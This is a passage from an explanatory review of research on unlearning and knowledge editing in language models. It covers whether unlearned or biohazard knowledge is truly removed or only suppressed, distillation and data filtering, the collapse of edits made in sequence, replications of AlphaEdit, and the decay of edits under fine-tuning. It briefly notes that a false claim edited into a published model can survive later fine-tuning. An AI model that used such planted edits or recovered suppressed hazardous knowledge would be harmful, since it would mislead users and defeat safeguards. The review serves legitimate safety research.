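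To check that the test can detect hidden facts, they also hid some on purpose. They taught a set of birthdays to the lower half of a model's layers, then applied unlearning only to the upper half, so the lower half still held the birthdays. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%. An unlearning method that hid each fact in a separate place might still pass the test, so a low recovery rate is weaker evidence of removal than a high rate is of suppression. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another, so it can't be used for a skill such as programming.

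Other studies have found suppression with different tests. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports methods that reduced accuracy on the forgotten items to 0% but left the information fully recoverable. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that questions that depend on several facts often recovered unlearned knowledge more easily than direct questions did. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) applied a version of the retraining test to 18 erased concepts, using paragraphs that left out the answers, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues had done with PISCES.

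### Copying a model into a fresh network

If unlearning leaves the old knowledge in the weights, one solution is to start with new weights. Distillation trains one network to reproduce another's output probabilities. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) used this method to separate a model's behavior from the knowledge stored in its weights.

Researchers trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another only on English. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they next trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A randomly initialized model trained to match the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The researchers found the same pattern when they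 tried to remove multiplication and division from a model but keep addition and subtraction.

In practice, getting the English-only model would mean training again without the unwanted text. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning to the bilingual model and distilled the result into a fresh network. The fresh network relearned Korean much more slowly than the unlearned model, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model never trained on Korean. It was trained only on the unlearned model's outputs, which no longer showed much Korean.

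A cheaper version damages the old weights instead of replacing them:

new w = (1 − α) · w + α · β · n

Here w is a weight after unlearning, n is random noise, β sets the size of the noise, and α runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which leaves only noise. Distillation then repairs the damaged network. A larger α makes relearning slower, but the repair takes more computation. At the strongest setting, the repaired network resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60% to 80% of the computation needed for retraining.

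These results come from models with about 100 million parameters. In a test on Gemma 2 2B, the method also slowed relearning, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by nearly 5% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they used too little text for the repair, only 0.015% of the amount used in the original training.

### Leaving the material out of training

Filtering removes unwanted text before training starts, so the model learns much less of it in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological hazards and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models given safeguards after training could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.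 However, the filtered models could still use the hazardous information when it was in the prompt.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found filtering much less durable in *DETER*, which used medicine as a harmless stand-in. They removed the most medical fifth of a training corpus, then measured how much medical text a filtered model had to be trained on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. A model with about a billion parameters needed 100,000 tokens, or 150,000 after RMU. It needed 2.1 million when they also trained it at regular intervals to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

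The two studies measured different things. Predicting medical text depends partly on style and vocabulary, which a model may pick up quickly without learning many facts. Glarou and Jaggi's retraining text also contained medical knowledge that a model could learn for the first time. Slow progress in their test may mean that less medical knowledge was left in the weights, or that the model had become harder to teach. Deeb and Roger's test avoids this ambiguity because it never shows the model the facts it will be tested on.

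### When suppression is enough

Suppressing the old fact is usually enough to correct an outdated answer, and can even be better than removing it. If Washington, D.C., were renamed Franklin, a model would still need the old name to answer questions about the 1963 March on Washington. But it should use the new name for the present-day city, even when an old document in the prompt uses the former one. Corrections made with RLEdit and UltraEdit would probably be too unreliable to ensure this, but the model's retention of the old name would not itself be a fault.

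For hazardous knowledge, whether suppression is enough depends on who has the weights. Deeb and Roger accept that making information hard enough to reach could be sufficient for safety, though they think developers tend to overestimate how well they have done this. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also monitor how people use it. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can retrain them, and suppression offers much less protection.

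Suppressing personal data doesn't satisfy a legal duty to erase it if the model can still be made to reveal it. Lee and colleagues trace much of the research on unlearning to the "right to be forgotten", a person's right to have such data deleted. Exact unlearning requires the weights to match those of a model retrained without the data, which is impractical for large language models. Approximate unlearning requires only that the outputs be similar to that model's. The experiment with Korean shows that this standard is too weak for erasure, because a model can match the outputs almost perfectly and still retain much of the knowledge it was meant to lose.

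Removing one document may also leave the fact in place. If a person's address appears on several websites, a model retrained without one of them can still learn it from the others. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) describes two approaches that are more dependable. A developer can rebuild the model without the record, which takes more training, or keep personal records outside the model and let it look them up. With the second approach, the developer can remove the address by deleting a database entry, provided the model never learned the address from its training text.

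## Whether edits last through many edits, more training and ordinary use

In most tests of an editing method, researchers make one edit, ask the model a few questions about it and restore the original weights. Someone using editing to keep a model up to date would make thousands of edits to the same weights, and might also train the model further for some task. People would also ask about the new facts in their own words. Edits are much less reliable under these conditions than in the standard tests.

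### How small overlaps add up

A rank-one edit gives every other key a share of its correction, depending on how much that key overlaps with the edited one. After n edits, the output for an unrelated key q has changed by

s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ

where rᵢ is the correction made by edit i, and sᵢ is the share of it that q receives. Suppose every share is 1% and all the corrections are equally long. If they point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the length of their sum grows with the square root of n. The output for q then moves by about a tenth of a full correction after 100 edits, and by a whole one after 10,000. If the corrections all point the same way, 100 edits are enough to move it by a whole correction. A single mask could reverse most ROME edits, which suggests that edits have something in common and cancel less than random changes would. The key q may also belong to an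 earlier edit, so new edits can undo old ones.

Early neural networks had the same problem. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums involving the number 1, and then on 17 involving the number 2. After one round of training on the second set, the network could no longer answer the first. They called this catastrophic interference, and found it when a network learned things in sequence but not when it learned everything together. The cause is the same as in the onion example, where learning about gorillas changed weights that the network also used for chimpanzees.

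Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, found a similar effect in edited language models. They used ROME to insert up to 1,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J, one at a time, and repeated this with four random sets of facts. At first almost every new edit succeeded, but the locality score fell steadily, the model lost some earlier edits, and it got worse at tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. Then, between 100 and 1,000 edits depending on the set, the model abruptly lost nearly all the earlier edits and could no longer do any of the tasks.

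A single edit caused each of these collapses. On average, these edits moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit, and each disabled the model even when the researchers applied it alone to the original weights. The edit in *KnowledgeDebugger* that placed China in Antarctica did similar damage.

MEMIT lasted longer than ROME. When Gupta and colleagues used it to make 2,000 edits to GPT-J one at a time, the sudden failure came after about 1,400, and until then the model lost only about a third as many earlier edits as with ROME. The edit that triggered the collapse did no such harm when it was made first, so it was not the sole cause. The researchers attribute the collapse to the edited layers drifting so far from their original weights that the rest of the network, which was trained to work with those weights, can no longer use their output.

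### AlphaEdit and the directions that stored keys don't use

AlphaEdit, published in 2025, tries to prevent this damage by confining each change to directions that stored keys don't use. It collects a sample of keys for knowledge that the model should keep, as the columns of a matrix K₀. A standard decomposition of K₀K₀ᵀ then finds the directions in which those keys have practically no component. The matrix P keeps the part of a vector that lies in these directions and removes the rest, so it turns every key in K₀ into zero. For any change Δ, however large,

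(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the layer's output for the sampled knowledge stays the same. Suresh and Hariharan give the complete edit as

new W = W + R K₁ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + λI)⁻¹

K₁ holds the keys for the new facts and R holds the corrections, as in MEMIT. Kₚ holds the keys of facts edited earlier, which the formula is also meant to protect. The constant λ limits the size of the change, and I is the identity matrix.

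The two-dimensional memory used earlier for ROME shows what the projection does. Suppose the only key in the sample is the Louvre's, (0.6, 0.8), and λ is too small to matter. The one unused direction is then (0.8, −0.6), and the edit spreads its correction as follows:

| Key | Share without the projection | Share with it |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | 100% | 100% |
| (0.96, 0.28), the same subject after other words | 96% | 75% |
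| (0.6, 0.8), the Louvre, in the sample | 60% | 0% |
| (0, 1), a fact missing from the sample | 0% | −75% |

The projection protects the Louvre completely, but the edit now carries over less well to other wordings and strongly pushes a fact missing from the sample in the opposite direction. A real layer can avoid much of this because it has thousands of dimensions, but the guarantee still covers only the keys in the sample.

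### What held when others repeated the work

The AlphaEdit paper reported better results than MEMIT and two other methods on three models, with up to 3,000 edits. In 2026, Suresh and Hariharan reran the released code, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100. On CounterFact, their scores for success, paraphrase and locality were within about one point of the published ones. On Llama 3 8B, for example, they got a success score of 99.3, compared with the published 98.9. Locality still fell by about 20 points on that model in both the original study and the rerun, so the guarantee didn't protect many of the neighboring facts in the test.

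They then continued to 10,000 edits:

| Model | Success: 2,000 edits | 5,000 | 10,000 | Locality: no edits | 2,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 | 87.1 | 66.5 | 44.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 | 89.5 | 69.0 | 52.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 | 78.1 | 66.1 | 51.8 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 | 83.4 | 75.7 | 62.2 |

A model that chose at random between the old and new answers would score about 50. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the unused directions may fill up at around 5,000 edits, but GPT-J's recovery is hard to explain that way. If the first 5,000 edits had stayed at 48% and all of the next 5,000 had succeeded, the final score would be about 74, not 97.8. Most of the lost edits would have had to start working again while the researchers inserted other facts. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or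 an artifact of the evaluation. A fault in the measurement at 5,000 edits would also explain it.

The damage to Llama 3 8B is better established, because it also appears in other tests. After 10,000 edits, its score on yes-or-no reading questions had fallen from above 0.8 to below 0.1, and its MMLU score from about 0.6 to about 0.1.

AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models. Its success score was 45.3 on Gemma 2 2B and 48.9 on Phi-3, compared with 99.8 on Qwen2.5 3B. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream, so a correction may be larger or smaller than the formula specified when it reaches the stream. The Phi-3 result is harder to interpret because the model scored close to chance before any edit.

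The scores for generated text didn't match the published ones. For Llama 3 8B, the published score for consistency with the new facts was 32.4, but the rerun gave 3.4 and the text was often incoherent. Suresh and Hariharan found a probable bug in the code that generates text. Replacing that code seemed to fix the problem for the unedited models but not for the edited ones. So an edited model can score almost perfectly on a test that compares two probabilities and still write badly.

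The number of edits made at once also affects the results. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, made 10,000 CounterFact edits one at a time and counted an edit as a success only if the new answer was the model's top prediction. AlphaEdit scored 83.7% on GPT-J but zero on Llama 3 8B, which had collapsed. Larger batches gave much better results.

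Their own method, GEDIT, blocks changes in the directions that stored keys use most and limits changes elsewhere. It also adjusts the limit for each fact. An edit makes a fraction E/(1 + E) of the full correction to the layer's output, where E is larger for keys in little-used directions and smaller when the limit is strict. GEDIT sets the limit so that E is the same for every edit. If E is 2, each edit makes two-thirds of its correction. Adding only the first of these ideas to AlphaEdit raised its score on Llama 3 8B from zero to 77.8%. This suggests that the collapse isn't inevitable, though the result comes from GEDIT's own developers.

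### Letting the model answer in its own words

In the usual tests, a model gets hints that no user would give it. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed these hints in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They built a test called QAEdit from three collections of ordinary questions, keeping only those the model got wrong before editing. The answer to one question, who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, is Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen. In the usual tests, the model sees "Wilhelm Conrad" before it has to produce "Röntgen", even if it would have started with another name. These tests also cut off the output at the length of the right answer and give credit for every matching token.

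Yang and colleagues instead put an instruction before the question, let the model continue from its own words until it stopped, and had another language model judge the answer. They traced the effect of each change on 3,000 questions, using Llama 3 8B edited with ROME:

| Test conditions | Answers counted as right |
|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5% |
| With an instruction before the question | 93.0% |
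| And the model continues from its own words | 85.1% |
| And another model judges the answer | 78.3% |
| And the model decides when to stop | 55.6% |

The largest drop came from letting the model end its own answers. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept going, repeating Röntgen's name or adding something false. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one model wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Although a user would still see a bad answer, some of these failures happened because the edit disturbed how the model finishes an answer, not because the new fact was missing.

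The next table compares six methods on Llama 2 7B. For the last two columns, the researchers made 1,000 edits one after another and again let the model answer freely:

| Method | Usual test, one edit | Free answers, one edit | Free answers, 1,000 edits | Locality, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (FT-M) | 100.0 | 61.1 | 53.1 | 7.2 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
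| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 100.0 |
| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 | 19.5 | 18.4 |

The six methods averaged about 97% in the usual test and 38.5% when the model answered freely. After 1,000 edits, the average across this model and two others was about 9%. The ROME results come from R-ROME, which corrects an inconsistency in how the original code computed keys, so that inconsistency can't be the only reason ROME fails in long sequences of edits. GRACE and WISE keep new facts in added modules. GRACE's perfect locality means little, because the model hardly ever answered correctly about an edited fact when it answered freely.

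MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits in a single batch, much as the networks of 1989 did better when they learned everything together. But no method or batch size in that test got even 30% of the answers right on Llama 3 8B.

A test of editing is more informative when it uses only questions the model gets wrong, because right answers after the edit can't be knowledge it already had. Unedited Llama 3 8B already scores 37.0 on ZsRE, an older set of questions, when answers are scored by matching tokens. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) tested editing only on model errors, using more than 6,000 from 26 topics. It reports that most methods had limited success on all five of its measures, and that earlier tests had not shown how well editing corrects real mistakes.

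An edited model can fail to give the new fact when the prompt is worded slightly differently. Gupta and colleagues edited facts using ZsRE questions, then tested the successful edits by giving the model sentences to complete. It failed about 70% of the time. For example, one edit set Martha Neumark's year of birth to 1904, but the model completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

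### How much else an edit changes

The standard locality score can miss damage. If an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome also changed the model's answer for the Louvre's location from Paris to Lyon, the score would stay the same as long as Rome remained less likely than Paris.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, compare the model with its earlier self instead of with a list of right answers. They take the k likeliest next tokens for an unrelated question before and after editing, and calculate

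overlap = (tokens on both lists) / k

With k = 1, this is the share of questions for which the top token stays the same. They made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in one batch:

| Facts edited | Method | Standard locality before | Standard locality after | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | MEMIT | 89.3 | 87.7 | 76.8% |
| CounterFact | AlphaEdit | 89.3 | 87.2 | 71.2% |
| ZsRE | MEMIT | 38.6 | 43.3 | 46.0% |
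| ZsRE | AlphaEdit | 38.6 | 45.3 | 32.6% |

On CounterFact, AlphaEdit seemed to lower locality by only two points, yet the model's top token changed for more than a quarter of the unrelated questions. On ZsRE, the standard score even rose after editing. That score counts how many tokens of a listed answer the model predicts correctly when given the earlier ones. Before editing, Llama 3's answers matched only about a third of the listed ones. It still scored 37.6 on the other two-thirds, because the later tokens of a name can often be predicted from the earlier ones.

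The standard scores also barely change with how strongly a method protects other knowledge. When Liu, Xu and colleagues varied the strength of MEMIT's protection by a factor of 10,000, the standard score on CounterFact stayed between 87.1 and 89.7, while the share of unchanged top tokens ranged from 74.1% to 95.4%.

The new measure has the opposite weakness, since it counts harmless changes as damage. A model that starts its answer with "Paris" instead of "The" has changed its top token without losing any knowledge. Such changes may explain part of the low result on ZsRE. After AlphaEdit's edits, the share of unrelated questions that the model answered in exactly the listed form rose from 0.2% to 6.8%, which suggests that the edits also taught it to answer more briefly. The true damage probably lies between the two measures' estimates.

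Using a different test, Luo and colleagues found that editing improved accuracy on questions from the edited subject but made answers less stable on questions from other subjects and on questions designed to mislead the model.

### Training an edited model further

Companies often fine-tune a model, meaning they train it further for a particular task. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested whether edits survive this. They edited models with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, then trained them on 170,000 common-sense questions. They compared full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, and DoRA, a variant of LoRA that treats the size and direction of the weights separately. The table shows the success scores for 10,000 edits from ZsRE:

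| Model | Editor | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 96.6 | 66.5 | 67.8 | 89.4 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 89.8 | 50.0 | 23.6 | 74.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 62.6 | 20.3 | 20.7 | 63.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 62.3 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 22.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 48.6 | 48.6 | 48.2 | 14.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | AlphaEdit | 84.3 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 24.4 |

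AlphaEdit lost more points than MEMIT in seven of the nine comparisons. The effect of each kind of training depended on the model. Full fine-tuning did the least damage to GPT-J's edits and the most to Llama 2's. Smaller numbers of edits sometimes survived completely. After 100 CounterFact edits, for example, GPT-J's success score stayed at 99 or 100 with every editor and kind of training.

LoRA leaves the edited weights unchanged, so an edit that fails after LoRA is still in the model, but the add-on matrices override it. The results for GPT-2 XL also support the view that editing suppresses old answers. After 100 CounterFact edits with AlphaEdit, full fine-tuning lowered the success score from 100 to 19, close to the unedited model's 22. For most of the edited facts, the model again assigned the old answer a higher probability than the new one, although the fine-tuning questions were about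 common sense, not those facts.

This decay can undo corrections that people want to keep, but it is too unreliable to remove harmful edits. If someone inserted a false claim into a model and published the model, some versions fine-tuned by others would still output the claim. Cheng and colleagues found that training only the edited layers removed edits effectively but slightly reduced the model's performance on the new task. This method requires knowing which layers were edited.

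### Putting the new fact in a document

Another way to update a model's answers is to give it the new fact when someone asks a question, without changing its weights. In this approach, called retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents for passages that match the question and adds the best ones to the prompt. If Washington, D.C., were renamed Franklin, whoever maintains the collection would add a document about the new name, and even ten thousand such additions would leave the weights unchanged.

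In 2026 experiments on surface compliance by Gu, Huang and colleagues, an unedited Llama 3 8B chose the new answer about 89% of the time when its prompt included a short passage supporting that answer. Without a passage, the model reached 79.4% when edited with AlphaEdit, the best of the three editors tested. The comparison gives the unedited model an advantage, because the researchers supplied the right passage and a real system would have to find it.

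Finding the right entry gets harder as a collection of new facts grows. As its list grew, MeLLo, the program that looks up new facts, lost much of its accuracy with GPT-J, but little with GPT-3.5 and facts that had really changed. A fact in the prompt can also be easier to dislodge than one trained into the weights, as Slocum and colleagues found with false facts. This matters less for a true fact with a document to support it. Yang and colleagues tested only changes to the model itself, and they accept that putting new facts in the prompt may work better on their questions.

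Editing requires less processing per question than retrieval. GEDIT made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in about 12 hours on one graphics processor, or about four seconds each, and an edited model answers as fast as before. Retrieval needs a search for every question and lengthens the prompt. Adding a 200-token passage to a 20-token question makes the prompt 11 times as long. Liu, Liu and colleagues mention this extra processing as a drawback of keeping edits in an outside memory. But an edit avoids it only as long as the edit lasts. A company that fine-tunes its model may have to make the edits again each time, and it has to check the rest of the model's knowledge after every round.
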